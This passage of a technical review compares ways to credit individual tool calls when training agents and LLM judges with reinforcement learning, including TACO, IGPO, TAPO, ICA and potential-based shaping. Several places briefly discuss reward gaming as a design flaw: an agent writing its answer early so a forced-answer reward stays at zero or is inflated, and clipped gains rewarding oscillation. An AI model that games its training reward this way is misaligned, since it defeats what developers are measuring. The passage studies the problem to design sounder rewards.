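*TACO* forces an early answer. It trains a vision-language model to answer questions about images. The agent can write code that crops, enlarges or rotates the image. Just before the code runs, the training software inserts the header that opens a final answer, so the agent has to answer at once. It does the same after the agent has seen the tool's result and reasoned about it. A rule-based checker scores each answer $a$ with $r(a)$, which is +1 if the answer is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is no valid answer. The value of the call is

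$$\Delta = r(a_2) - r(a_1)$$

where $a_1$ is the answer before the call and $a_2$ the answer after it. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one gets +2, the reverse gets −2, and a call that leaves the result unchanged gets 0. Both answers follow from the same reasoning before the call, so anything the agent already knew cancels out. If the agent writes its answer down early, both forced answers copy it and $\Delta$ stays at zero.

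The trained 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for PyVision-RL, the best similar agent in the comparison, and 56.5% for the model it started from. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, it scored 89.6% and took 2.3 seconds per question, while PyVision-RL scored 88.7% and took 3.6 seconds.

These results don't isolate the value of the call-level reward, because the rival agents had different training recipes. Tests of single components isolate it better. On five benchmarks the full method averaged 72.0%, and a version that rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of their difference averaged 67.5%. But the sum rewards the agent for writing its answer early, and *TACO* reports signs of this during training, so the 4.5-point gap compares a sound call-level reward with a faulty one. For the comparison with plain GRPO, the paper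 gives training curves, on which TACO ends with the highest reward, but no benchmark scores. When the weight of the call-level reward was varied from 0.05 to 0.50, the twelve-benchmark average stayed between 67.7% and 68.1%. TACO also uses $\Delta$ to decide which tokens receive credit for the final answer. Without that step the five-benchmark average was 70.0%, so this second use of $\Delta$ seems to account for about two points.

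*TACO* acknowledges that the difference $\Delta$ reflects the agent's reasoning after it sees the new image as well as the tool's output, because that reasoning has no counterpart before the call to cancel it. The paper describes $\Delta$ as the value of taking the whole "tool branch", meaning the code, the image and the reasoning that follows, and argues that this is what the agent controls when it decides to call the tool.

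That defence is fair if the aim is to train the decision to call, but weaker if the aim is to find out whether the output helped. A judge that makes its first call halfway through comparing two responses would improve just by finishing the comparison, whatever the search returned. One control would be to replace the output with "no results found" and let the judge reason for about as long as before giving a verdict. Any difference between that verdict and the original one would be due mostly to the output. This control requires one extra stretch of reasoning per call.

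Another limit of TACO's score is that all the calls in a run share one value, because the agent gives its second answer after the last call. *TACO* notes that nearly all its experiments involved a single call. On the biographies, the first search, the reworded search and the word count would each receive the value of the whole branch, 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. This avoids the mistake of giving both searches nothing, but it doesn't separate the useful search from the redundant one.

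The score also ignores how confident the agent is, because TACO uses only its single most likely answer. Suppose A is correct and a judge picks A after searching. The search would earn 0 if the judge had given A a probability of 0.51 beforehand, but +2 if that probability had been 0.49. With only two possible verdicts, a judge will often start near 0.5.

### Resampling the rest of the run

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, studied teams of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems by writing messages to each other. They did not train reward models, but the structure is similar, because each step reads the text so far and adds to it. Their method, C3, goes back to a chosen point in a run, samples several alternative messages, and continues each one to the end a number of times. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average result after alternative $j$, and every alternative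 gets the same number of continuations, its credit is

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\hat Q_k$$

where $n$ is the number of alternatives. For a judge, the alternatives would be different queries, or a verdict with no call at all. The credit then estimates the advantage of a call as the previous section defined it. Quoted results can't distort it, because the judge writes all the later text afresh for each alternative.

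On a two-agent team, Chen and colleagues ranked alternatives using four continuations each and compared the ranking with one based on 16 fresh continuations. The rank correlation was 0.69, close to the 0.73 between two rankings that each used 16. A learned model predicting each alternative's value, trained on the same runs, reached only 0.29. With the same budget of eight runs per problem, the team scored 82.8% on MATH500 when trained with C3 and 74.5% when trained with one score for each whole run. That test capped each message at 512 tokens. With a cap of 2,048 and one trained model per method, C3 improved on the untrained team by only 2.3 points across four benchmarks, compared with 1.2 for a method with a learned value model.

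The budget was manageable because restarts reuse the text before the changed message. Generating two first messages and four continuations of each takes 10 messages in total, while eight separate two-message runs take 16. The developer would lose this saving by restarting a ten-call judge after every call.

Restarting also requires the record to contain everything that affects what happens next. A Python call on fixed data meets this condition. A web search may return different pages a week later, so the developer has to store the outputs or accept the variation as noise. It may be impossible to restore the live computers that VeriCUA's judge inspects.

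### What a blank message changes

A developer could also restart the run with the call's output blanked out and compare the result with the original. Chen and colleagues prove that a comparison of this kind, in which a blank or "null" message replaces an agent's message, estimates something other than the advantage. In their setting, later steps receive the message word for word, so a blank is always distinguishable from a real message. The replacement therefore shifts the distribution of what those steps receive by a total variation distance of at least $1 - \pi(\varnothing)$, where $\pi(\varnothing)$ is the probability that the agent would have written the blank itself. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Agents almost never write blanks, so the shift is usually close to 1.

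The effect on the result is

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{\text{present}}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{blank}}[V],\qquad |B| \le \mathrm{osc}(V)\cdot \mathrm{TV}$$

Here $V$ is the expected result given what a later step reads, $\mathrm{osc}(V)$ is the gap between its highest and lowest values, and $\mathrm{TV}$ is the shift. A large shift can be harmless if the later steps would do equally well on either text. Neither $\mathrm{osc}(V)$ nor $\mathrm{TV}$ depends on how many runs the developer samples, so averaging over more runs doesn't shrink $B$.

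In the simplified biography example from the previous section, the state value was 0.64. With a blank in place of the tool's output, the judge has to guess and is right half the time, so $B$ is $0.64 - 0.5 = 0.14$.

| Query | Action value | Advantage (minus 0.64) | Ablation credit (minus 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-worded | 0.78 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Badly worded | 0.57 | −0.07 | +0.07 |

Ablation credit is 0.14 too high for both queries. The error is the same for every alternative at one point in a run, so the order of the queries and the gap between them stay correct. But the badly worded query is worse than what the judge does on average, so its credit should be negative, and ablation credit is positive. Subtracting the mean credit of several queries sampled at that point removes the error.

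Comparing credits between different points in a run is less safe, because each point has its own offset. Once the judge has found the year, blanking the reworded search lowers the probability of a correct verdict only from 0.86 to 0.85, an ablation credit of 0.01. The badly worded first query gets 0.07, even though it is below average for its point and the reworded search is about average for its own.

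The 0.28 for the well-worded search is its value of information, so the offset is an error only if a developer uses ablation credit as an advantage. The guarantee about order also assumes that the judge rewrites the rest of the run. Deleting an output but keeping the later text does not guarantee the order, because the later text and quotations differ from query to query.

A judge that continues after a deletion may also search again. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies a data-analysis agent whose tool outputs overflow its context. It leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate policy to decide how much of each output to keep. When the policy cut something the agent needed later, the agent often called the tool again. Comparing final answers would miss most of that harm, so TRACER's training reward also subtracts a penalty for repeated calls. A developer who resamples a judge's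 runs could count repeated calls in the same way.

Rerunning the agent for every output would have taken a lot of compute, so Lin and colleagues trained a small model to predict success, token use and repeated calls. The credit for a cut compares the model's predictions for the shortened and full outputs. On held-out runs, the predicted number of repeated calls had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real number, and they report that the credit scores also correlate with the effects of actually cutting single outputs. Token use fell by 29% to 46% compared with keeping everything, with similar or higher success. A learned predictor might therefore make ablation credit practical for judges too. However, one reached only 0.29 on mathematics teams, which is a reason to test any such predictor against real deletions first.

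### Comparing runs that already exist

GRPO already samples several runs per prompt, and some contain a given call while others don't. Two methods for training search agents use these differences instead of deliberate deletions. They need no extra generation, but two runs usually differ in more than one call.

Dong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, looked for useful calls in failed runs. Their agents answer questions about images using image search, text search and a zoom tool. For each call in a failed run, TAPO looks for equivalent calls in successful runs on the same question. If it finds a close enough match, it reduces the penalty on the failed run's call:

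$$A_k = \min\big(\hat A + \beta\cdot \text{sim}\cdot \text{sup}\cdot \bar A^{+},\ 0\big)$$

$\hat A$ is the failed run's ordinary GRPO advantage, and $\bar A^{+}$ is the average advantage of the successful runs with a matching call. The similarity (sim) runs from 0 to 1, and the support (sup) is the share of successful runs that contain the call. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. The cap at zero prevents a call in a failed run from getting positive credit.

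In the biography example, suppose two of eight runs are right. Both contain the search for the birth year, and so does one of the failed runs. The right runs have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. With a similarity of 0.9 and $\beta = 0.25$, TAPO reduces the penalty on the failed run's search from −0.58 to −0.19. If six of the eight runs are right and five of those six contain the search, TAPO only reduces the penalty from −1.73 to −1.62. The correction is therefore strongest on hard prompts, where successes are rare.

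With that $\beta$, TAPO raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter agent from 56.3% to 59.6% with GRPO. With two related algorithms, GSPO and SAPO, it raised accuracy from 58.5% to 61.3% and from 57.8% to 60.5%, respectively. Dong and colleagues describe these gains as 4 to 6 percentage points, but by their own figures the gains are 2.7 to 3.3 points, a relative increase of about 5% to 6%. The matching took less than a second per training step.

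The gains are encouraging, but TAPO doesn't establish that the matched calls caused the successes. Support counts only successful runs. If all eight runs contain the same call, it has full support, even though its presence can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. This happens with image search, which takes no text arguments, so TAPO treats every image search on a question as the same call. The typical image search had a confidence score (similarity times support) of about 0.94. Typical text searches scored between 0.15 and 0.35, below the 0.5 that TAPO requires before it corrects anything. Much of the correction may therefore have gone to image searches, for which high support is weak evidence that the call helped.

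Dong and colleagues define a penalised call as wrongly penalised if runs containing it sometimes succeed. But on a prompt where the judge is right half the time, runs with a useless call also succeed half the time. The test should instead compare runs that contain the call with runs that don't.

Matching has its own problems. TAPO compares text queries by the words and letters they share. By its formula, "Jane Doe birth year" has a similarity of about 0.67 to "Jane Doe birth place" but only about 0.53 to "when was Jane Doe born", which seeks the same fact. TAPO also assumes that a call's arguments determine its value, regardless of what came before, so a judge that repeated its first search word for word would get the same relief for the repeat as for the original.

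TAPO might also work simply because it penalises tool use less overall. Under plain GRPO, the agents gradually made fewer calls and wrote shorter responses, and TAPO counteracted this. But it does seem to matter which calls get relief. With $\beta = 1$, removing the support factor made the relief larger and less selective, and accuracy fell from 59.7% to 55.0%, below plain GRPO. A stricter control would give the same total relief to randomly chosen calls.

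Pang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ICA*, made the comparison that TAPO lacks. They trained web-search agents and scored the evidence that a call returned, meaning a search result or a fetched page. For a piece of evidence $e$ the score is

$$\Delta_e = P(\text{success}\mid e\ \text{found}) - P(\text{success}\mid e\ \text{not found})$$

where both probabilities are shares of the runs on the same question. ICA uses the scores only to rank the evidence. It selects the top 10% for each type of tool, leaving out anything with a score of zero or less, and a call earns 1 if it returned at least one selected item and 0 otherwise. A good search in a failed run can therefore receive positive credit, which TAPO's cap rules out.

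Pang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter agent scored 69.9% on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, when trained with ICA, and 60.2% when trained with GSPO and no evidence scores. The difference is ten of the 103 questions they used. The evidence scores may not account for all of it, because unlike the GSPO baseline, ICA also softens the penalty for long failed runs, computes the update turn by turn and gives the final answer a fixed weight.

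All the runs in a comparison answer the same question, so its difficulty can't distort $\Delta_e$, but other events in those runs can. Suppose that in four of eight runs the judge finds the page with the birth year and reaches the right verdict. In the other four it guesses, and is right twice. The page scores 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50. If the judge first opened a useless index page in three of the four successful searches, and in no other run, the index scores 1.00 − 0.60 = 0.40. If it opened the index in all four, both pages score 0.50 and the ranking can't separate them. Pang and colleagues therefore describe the score as a measure of association.

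They also checked whether high-scoring evidence was useful in itself. They gave a model only part of the evidence and asked it to answer the question, grouping the runs by length so that longer searches couldn't explain the result. The model was right 71.0% of the time with the highest-scoring evidence, compared with 58.2% with a random selection of the same size and 50.2% with the lowest-scoring evidence. This test directly changes what the model reads, and it shows that the ranking picks out informative pages on average. It doesn't test each page separately, so an index page could still get credit for appearing alongside a good one.

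The evidence score would be weaker for a judge that chooses between two responses. A web agent that never finds the right page will rarely guess the answer to an open question, so the page might score close to 0.85 if runs that find it succeed 85% of the time. A judge without the page is still right half the time by guessing, which reduces the score to 0.35 and makes it harder to tell apart from chance. A developer could use ICA's ranking to choose a few promising calls, then resample the judge's runs without those outputs to see which ones the verdict depended on.

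## Credit from the change in the probability of the correct verdict

Ablation gave the two searches for the birth year almost no credit, because each made the other redundant. A developer can avoid this by scoring the calls in the order the judge made them and recording how far each one moved the judge towards the correct verdict. Write $v^*$ for the correct verdict, $s_0$ for the text before any call and $s_k$ for the text just after the output of call $k$. The information gain of the call is

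$$g_k = \log p(v^*\mid s_k) - \log p(v^*\mid s_{k-1})$$

For simplicity, this assumes that the judge's reasoning between calls leaves the probability where it was. With natural logarithms, the biography run gives these figures:

| Call | Probability of verdict A | Information gain | Ablation credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, search for the birth year | 0.50 to 0.85 | +0.531 | 0.01 |
| 2, reworded search | 0.85 to 0.86 | +0.012 | 0.00 |
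| 3, word count | 0.86 to 0.80 | −0.072 | −0.06 |

The three gains sum to 0.470, which is ln(0.80/0.50). Information gain, like any score computed in the order of the calls, depends on which call came first. The first search gets nearly all the credit here, and the second query gets all of it in the parcel example.

The word count was a sensible check, so its negative score looks unfair, but it should be offset by positive scores on other prompts, where the count shows that the wrong response broke the word limit. If the judge's probabilities are accurate before and after a check, the average gain from that check equals the mutual information between its output and the correct verdict, which can't be negative.

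Checks that confirm a verdict also receive credit. If a judge assigns its verdict a probability of 90% and then makes a perfectly reliable check, the check confirms the verdict in nine runs out of ten and receives a credit of ln(1.00/0.90) = 0.105. In the tenth run, it overturns the verdict and receives ln(1.00/0.10) = 2.303, so the average credit is 0.325.

### Why a fall in entropy is a poor substitute

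Entropy measures how uncertain the judge is, whichever verdict it favours. For two verdicts it is $-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is 0.693 when the judge is at 0.50 and 0.423 when it is at 0.85. If the search had returned a page about another person of the same name, and the probability of verdict A had dropped from 0.50 to 0.15, entropy would also have fallen to 0.423. A reward for reducing entropy would therefore be the same for both pages. The information gain, however, is −1.204 for the misleading page and +0.531 for the page about the right person.

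Entropy also penalises some useful calls. If a search raises the probability a judge gives the correct verdict from 0.10 to 0.50, the judge no longer favours the wrong verdict, but its entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693. The information gain for the same call is +1.609.

*InfoPO* (2026), which trains agents that question a user over several turns, has a similar weakness for this purpose. It scores each piece of feedback by comparing the probability of the agent's actual next action with and without that feedback. This needs no reference answer, but it gives credit for changing what the agent does, even for the worse. *InfoPO* therefore combines this score with the outcome reward.

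### How to read the probability out of a run

The developer can force a verdict after each tool output, much as TACO forces an answer. But instead of letting the model write the verdict, the training software adds the correct label and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the label's tokens. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, do this for search agents and call the method IGPO. They append the sentence "Now there's enough information to answer" and then the reference answer in the agent's usual answer format. For a reference answer $a$ with $L$ tokens, the score is

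$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(a_j\mid q, o_{\le t}, a_{<j})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the agent, $q$ the question and $o_{\le t}$ the run up to turn $t$. A turn consists of some reasoning, a call and its output. To save computation, they attach one copy of the answer for every turn to the end of the run and mask the model's attention so that each copy depends only on the text up to its own turn. This scores the whole run in one pass and adds less than 0.02% to the time of a training step.

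Free-text answers make the score hard to interpret. A page might make the agent more likely to write "in the spring of 1954" when the reference answer is "1954", and the score would understate the improvement. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of all the accepted answers, but nobody can list every acceptable wording. Averaging over tokens also means that the score is no longer the log-probability of the whole answer.

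A two-way verdict removes most of these problems. The label is usually one token, and the developer can divide its probability by the total for both labels. This matters because a model may put much of its probability on words that are not verdicts. Suppose it gives 0.30 to "A", 0.30 to "B" and 0.40 to other words before a call, and an irrelevant output changes these to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The raw log-probability of "A" rises by 0.405, although the output has no bearing on which response is better. With the correction, the probability of "A" is 0.50 before and after the call, so the gain is zero.

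The gains are also on a different scale. Dou (2026), in *CIGPO*, reports gains between −17 and +29 for free-text answers. A judge that starts with a probability of 0.50 for the correct verdict can gain at most ln 2 = 0.693 over a whole run, but it loses 3.9 if that probability falls to 0.01. A few runs with badly misleading tool outputs could therefore dominate an update.

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) avoids token probabilities, describing them as potentially unreliable. It trains a searcher separately from the model that writes the answer. The answer model writes an answer after every search, and each search is scored by the change in reward. This tests what the model would actually say, but the same method would give noisier credit for a judge's tool calls. If the true probability of the correct verdict rises from 0.50 to 0.85, the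 difference between one sampled verdict before the call and one after it has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of about 0.61. Reading the label's probability before and after the call gives the 0.35 directly.

### When the judge has already made up its mind

Suppose the judge writes "A looks more accurate" before it searches, which raises the probability of verdict A to 0.97. The search then confirms the year and raises the probability only to 0.99, a gain of 0.020 instead of 0.531, even though the query and page are the same. Forced answers in TACO had the same weakness.

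An early commitment to the wrong verdict distorts the score in the other direction. If the judge writes "B looks more accurate", the probability of A might fall to 0.05, and the page with the right year might raise it only to 0.10 because the model tends to stick to what it has written. That small increase has a gain of 0.693, more than the search received when it settled the question. If the developer scores only the calls, the judge receives no penalty for the sentence that lowered the probability from 0.50 to 0.05.

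IGPO measures the change in probability from one tool output to the next, so the reasoning before a call counts as part of that call's turn. The careless sentence therefore lowers the turn's credit, but reasoning that works out what the first page means also counts towards the second call. To credit both correctly, a developer has to measure the probability just before each call and just after its output, and score the reasoning between one call's output and the next call as a separate step.

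CIGPO's formula includes only the question and the documents read so far in the scored text, not the agent's reasoning. This prevents an early conclusion from affecting the score, but it also leaves out any useful work the judge did between calls, such as adding the transit time to the dispatch day. Telling the judge to withhold any preference until the last call would allow that work to stay in the scored text, though the judge may not always follow the instruction.

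### Search agents trained on information gain

The methods in this section train agents to answer questions, mostly by searching; none trains a reward model. IGPO normalises gains and outcome rewards separately within the group, then gives each turn the sum of its own gain, the later gains and the outcome reward. Wang and colleagues let the agents search Google for up to ten turns and sampled 16 runs per question. The scores below are F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, averaged over seven benchmarks.

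| Reward | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Both | 48.9 | 60.2 |

Training on information gain alone did slightly better than training on outcomes alone, and combining the two did far better than either. These comparisons use the same model and training set-up, so they are the clearest evidence that the gains add something to the outcome reward. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from crediting the right turn. Replacing every gain with the average for its run would help to measure this, because the agent would still get a more detailed reward than right or wrong.

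Wang and colleagues attribute the larger improvement in the 3B model to groups in which every run earns the same outcome reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. A weak agent produces such groups when it fails a hard question on every run. A judge that is guessing between two responses rarely produces them, since it would give the same verdict in all eight runs on fewer than 1% of prompts. At 95% accuracy, that share rises to about 66%. This benefit of information gain would therefore be small on the comparisons where a judge has most to learn, and largest on those it has nearly mastered.

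CIGPO shows an extreme form of the same problem. Dou trained a 3-billion-parameter agent to choose documents from a fixed pool and answer questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining several documents. With outcome-only GRPO, F1 rose from 0.252 to 0.430 after 50 training steps, then fell to zero as every run began to break the required format. All runs then got the same penalty, and the agent could not recover. With information gain added, F1 was 0.429 after 50 steps and 0.518 after 200.

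The two methods performed equally well at step 50, so CIGPO's lead comes from continuing to improve while GRPO collapsed. Because of limited hardware, Dou used only two runs per group, which makes identical rewards common, and did not test larger groups. CIGPO's exact-match accuracy fell from 0.242 to 0.150 in the last 100 steps, even as F1 rose. In Dou's data, the gains in a run summed to 4.06 on average when the answer was correct and 2.10 when it was wrong, so failed runs often contained useful reading too.

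*BiCAA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the gain with a test for redundant searches. It computes the likelihood of the agent's actual next step with and without the current turn in the text. The ratio of the two, divided by the run's average and clipped to between 0.5 and 1.5, becomes the turn's weight. The method multiplies a positive gain by the weight and divides a negative gain by it, so a turn that supports the next step gets more credit when it helps and loses less when it doesn't. In the biography run, the judge would have been about as likely to count the words without the reworded search, so that search's small gain would probably shrink further.

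A 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 53.0 F1 over seven benchmarks with the full method and 49.2 with unweighted gains. Shuffling the weights gave 48.5, so the weights help only when they match the right turns. Huang and colleagues took their baselines from other reports, so their comparisons with other methods are much weaker evidence. They list IGPO at 45.7 with a local copy of Wikipedia, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 60.2 with Google.

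### Which model should do the scoring

IGPO and BiCAA score answers with the model under training. CIGPO uses a frozen copy of the original model, which Dou prefers because the same text then gets the same score throughout training. But a frozen scorer could seriously handicap a judge. Xu and colleagues found that access to Python barely helped judges that had not been trained to use it. If the original model can't use a program's output to reach a better verdict, the probability it assigns to the correct verdict may hardly change after a useful call, and the call gets no credit.

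TIPS scores with a frozen copy of the agent, which it periodically replaces with a newer one. It trains with PPO, an algorithm that learns a separate critic model to predict rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter agent, Xie and colleagues report an average exact-match accuracy of 41.7% over seven benchmarks, compared with 37.3% for PPO on outcomes alone and 28.5% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter agent, the corresponding figures were 33.6%, 30.2% and 30.9%. A judge could use the same arrangement, so that its scorer learns to read tool outputs as the judge does.

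The reference label matters more than the choice of scorer when labels are unreliable, as they often are for preferences between responses. If the label in the biography example is mistakenly B, the search that found the right year gets ln(0.15/0.50) = −1.204 instead of +0.531. Outcome-only reward also penalizes the correct verdict in this case, but with information gain the penalty falls on the most useful call in the run.

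### Using the gain to choose which runs to extend

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, use the gain before the update, while the agent is still producing its runs. Their method, IGRPO, grows the runs for a question as a tree. At each stage it scores every unfinished run $h$ and picks the ones to continue with probability

$$p(h)\propto \exp\big(\eta\cdot \tfrac{1}{2}[s(h)+\Delta(h)]\big)$$

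where $s(h)$ is the current probability of the reference answer (averaged over its tokens), $\Delta(h)$ is the latest change in that probability, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the method favours promising runs. In the biography example, a run that has found the right page scores (0.85 + 0.35)/2 = 0.60, and one that has opened a useless page scores (0.50 + 0)/2 = 0.25. With $\eta = 5$, the method is almost six times as likely to extend the first run.

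The update still uses one advantage for each path through the tree, and that advantage nearly always comes from the outcome. The exceptions are paths that ran out of nodes to expand, whose reward comes from their accumulated gain. So training favors good calls because they appear in more of the data. Zhang and colleagues report that average accuracy improved over the strongest baseline by 2.9% for a 3B model and 1.8% for a 7B model. A judge trained this way would see fewer runs in which its searches found nothing, and so get less practice at deciding without good evidence.

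### Learning the value of each state

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, says IGPO's main limitation is that it needs a reliable estimate of the probability of success. A forced answer only shows how the agent would do if it stopped now. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) train a critic to predict whether the agent will eventually be right, after any further calls it makes. Their method, CARL, credits each step with the change in this prediction, $V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)$, and the final answer with $R-V(s_N)$, where $s_N$ is the text just before the answer and $R$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

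The critic therefore estimates the state value, which has the advantages and drawbacks described earlier. The first parcel query can earn credit immediately if the judge usually makes the second one too, but a judge that nearly always searches gets little credit for searching.

CARL also credits the query separately from the reading of its result. After each call, the agent writes a short note that replaces the raw output, and the critic scores the text before the call, after the output and after the note. In the simplified biography example, the value starts at 0.64 and rises to 0.85 when the search finds the page, so the search gets a credit of +0.21. If the judge then copies the year wrongly into its note and the value falls to 0.20, the note gets −0.65. The wrong verdict gets −0.20. The three credits add up to −0.64, which is the result (0) minus the starting value, and the search keeps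 its positive credit.

On three multi-step search benchmarks, CARL beat the best outcome-only baseline by an average of 6.7 points at 7B and 9.6 points at 3B. On questions that the 7B model could answer from memory, CARL used tools 53% less often than the PPO baseline and was 9.8 points more accurate. Kumar and colleagues first trained the critic on a selected mix of runs with and without tools, and omitting that stage lowered the HotpotQA score by about 9 points. A judge would need a similar mix, including pairs that it can already judge without tools. With that mix, it would not need forced verdicts, because the critic learns from final results alone.

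### Gains without a reference answer

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, replace the reference answer with the agent's own answers. They sample several runs on a question and group the final answers by meaning. Each group gets a weight $w(c)$, which is its share of the runs, adjusted for how well the tool outputs support the answer. The reward for turn $t$ of a run that ended in group $c$ is

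$$w(c)\,\big[\log \tilde p(c\mid s_t)-\log \tilde p(c\mid s_{t-1})\big]$$

where $\tilde p(c\mid s)$ is the probability of a few representative answers from the group. If one group holds all the weight and its only representative is the reference answer, this is ordinary information gain.

For a two-way verdict, the groups are A and B. Suppose six of eight runs end in A, which is correct, and two end in B. Ignoring the adjustment for evidence, a search that raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.85 in a run that ends in A receives a reward of 0.75 × 0.531 = 0.398. A misleading page that raises the probability of B by the same amount in a run that ends in B receives 0.25 × 0.531 = 0.133, whereas ordinary information gain would give it −1.204. If most runs reach the wrong verdict, the misleading calls receive the larger reward.

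The adjustment for evidence should guard against this. Hu and colleagues use a separate model to test whether a tool output supports the answer, which works when the answer is a fact that can be found on a page. No page will show that response A is better than response B, so a judge would need a test of the individual claims behind its verdict. Their method beat other label-free methods on seven search benchmarks and came close to outcome-only training with reference answers. In training judges, it would be best suited to unlabelled pairs.

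### Why the gains add up

Write $\Phi(s)=\log p(v^*\mid s)$. Every intermediate value of $\Phi$ enters the total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\Phi(s_k)-\Phi(s_{k-1})\big]=\Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The credits form a telescoping sum, so a judge can't increase its total by repeating a search unless the repeat raises the final probability of the correct verdict.

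In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved a theorem about extra rewards of this kind. Adding a reward of the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$ leaves the optimal policies unchanged, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. No other form of extra reward has this guarantee for every possible task. The method is called potential-based shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) restates the theorem in a discussion of language models.

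The guarantee requires the potential to depend only on the current state, which includes the correct label even though the judge can't see it. The discount factor $\gamma$ must be the one used for the return. Every step, including the verdict, must get its extra reward, and the potential must be zero once the run is over. The verdict step therefore gets an extra reward of $0-\Phi(s_K)$, which for the biography run is −ln 0.80 = 0.223.

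| Step | Its own extra reward | This and all later extra rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the birth year | +0.531 | 0.693 |
| Reworded search | +0.012 | 0.163 |
| Word count | −0.072 | 0.151 |
| Verdict | +0.223 | 0.223 |

An algorithm that credits each action with everything that follows it uses the right-hand column. The value there for the first search is 0.693, or −ln 0.50. It would still be 0.693 if the search had found nothing, because a smaller gain now leaves more to be gained later. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra return from any step onward equals $-\Phi$ of the state before that step, so it can't depend on what the call achieved.

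Shaping that meets all the conditions acts as a baseline. It can make updates less noisy, but on average it gives a call no more credit than the final result does. Xie and colleagues make the same observation about TIPS and set the final potential to zero in their derivation. They also use full returns without discounting, so if their training code follows the derivation, TIPS's improvement over PPO must come from less noisy updates or from making the critic's predictions easier to learn.

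### Where the methods depart from the theorem

Most of the methods drop at least one condition, and some of them give calls more direct credit as a result.

| Change | What it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No correction at the verdict | zero potential at the end | IGPO, CIGPO, BiCAA |
| Clipping large gains | the cancellation of intermediate terms | CIGPO, in principle |
| Subtracting the group's mean gain | the total, which now depends on the number of calls | IGPO, BiCAA |
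| A separate scale for each turn position | the cancellation of intermediate terms | A²TGPO |
| Discounting plain differences | the match with the discount factor | BiCAA |
| A target taken from the run's own final answer | dependence on the current state only | Self-Induced Outcome Potential |
| Replacing the scorer between updates | nothing within one update | TIPS |

Without the correction at the verdict, the judge is also rewarded for the log-probability of the correct verdict just before it answers. A higher log-probability usually means higher accuracy, but the two can conflict. Suppose one method always leaves the correct verdict with a probability of 0.80, while another leaves it with 0.99 in 85% of runs and 0.01 in the rest. The second method is right more often (84.3% of the time, compared with 80%), but its average log-probability is lower (−0.70, compared with −0.22). If the gains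 have a weight of more than about 0.09 relative to the verdict reward, training favours the less accurate method.

Using plain probabilities avoids this conflict. If the judge draws its verdict from the same probabilities that the developer reads out, the final probability of the correct verdict is the judge's expected accuracy, so rewarding both that probability and the verdict only counts accuracy twice. The gains in the biography run become 0.35, 0.01 and −0.06. IGRPO already measures gain as a difference in probabilities. Plain probabilities seem safer for a judge with two verdicts, but they require the judge to answer without much further reasoning after its last call.

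Clipping can give a judge a net reward even when its probability of the correct verdict ends where it started. With a cap of ±0.5, a fall from 0.80 to 0.20 brings a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1.386. If the probability then returns to 0.80 in three steps, through 0.32 and 0.50, each gain is below the cap, so the judge receives the full 1.386 and a net reward of 0.886. CIGPO's cap of ±50 is well outside the range of gains that Dou observed, so it had no effect on the totals.

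Normalisation also changes the totals, though less visibly. Subtracting the group's mean gain lowers every call's credit when that mean is positive, so a call with a small positive gain can end up with negative credit. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *A²TGPO*, also object to pooling all turns because a good first search uses up most of the available information, which makes later calls look poor by comparison. They compare each gain only with gains at the same turn of other runs on the same question, and report average improvements of about 1.7 points over earlier methods for training search agents.

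That remedy can give a search too much credit when little is left to find. Suppose the second searches in a group have a mean gain of 0.006 and a standard deviation of 0.004. The reworded search, with a gain of 0.012, is then 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and gets as much credit for its turn as an excellent first search would. Setting a minimum value for the standard deviation would prevent this. Chen and colleagues also found that the similarity between the texts of different runs falls with each turn, from 0.86 at the first to 0.42 at the fifth, so the comparison becomes less fair as runs get longer.

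The scorer can change between batches of runs. As long as one version scores every state in a batch, the intermediate terms cancel and the guarantee holds for that update. The next version supplies a different potential. Xie and colleagues saw small shifts in the returns after each replacement, until the critic had adjusted. The cancellation fails only if the scorer changes partway through a run, so that one version scores the state after a call and another scores the same state as the start of the next call.

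## Labels for individual calls

Ablation and information gain both derive a call's credit from its effect on the verdict. A process label is more direct, because a person, a rule or a model marks the call itself as good or bad. It can credit a check that only confirms the verdict, and it still works when the verdict was already settled before the call. But the label isn't tied to accuracy, so its quality depends on the labeller's idea of a good call.

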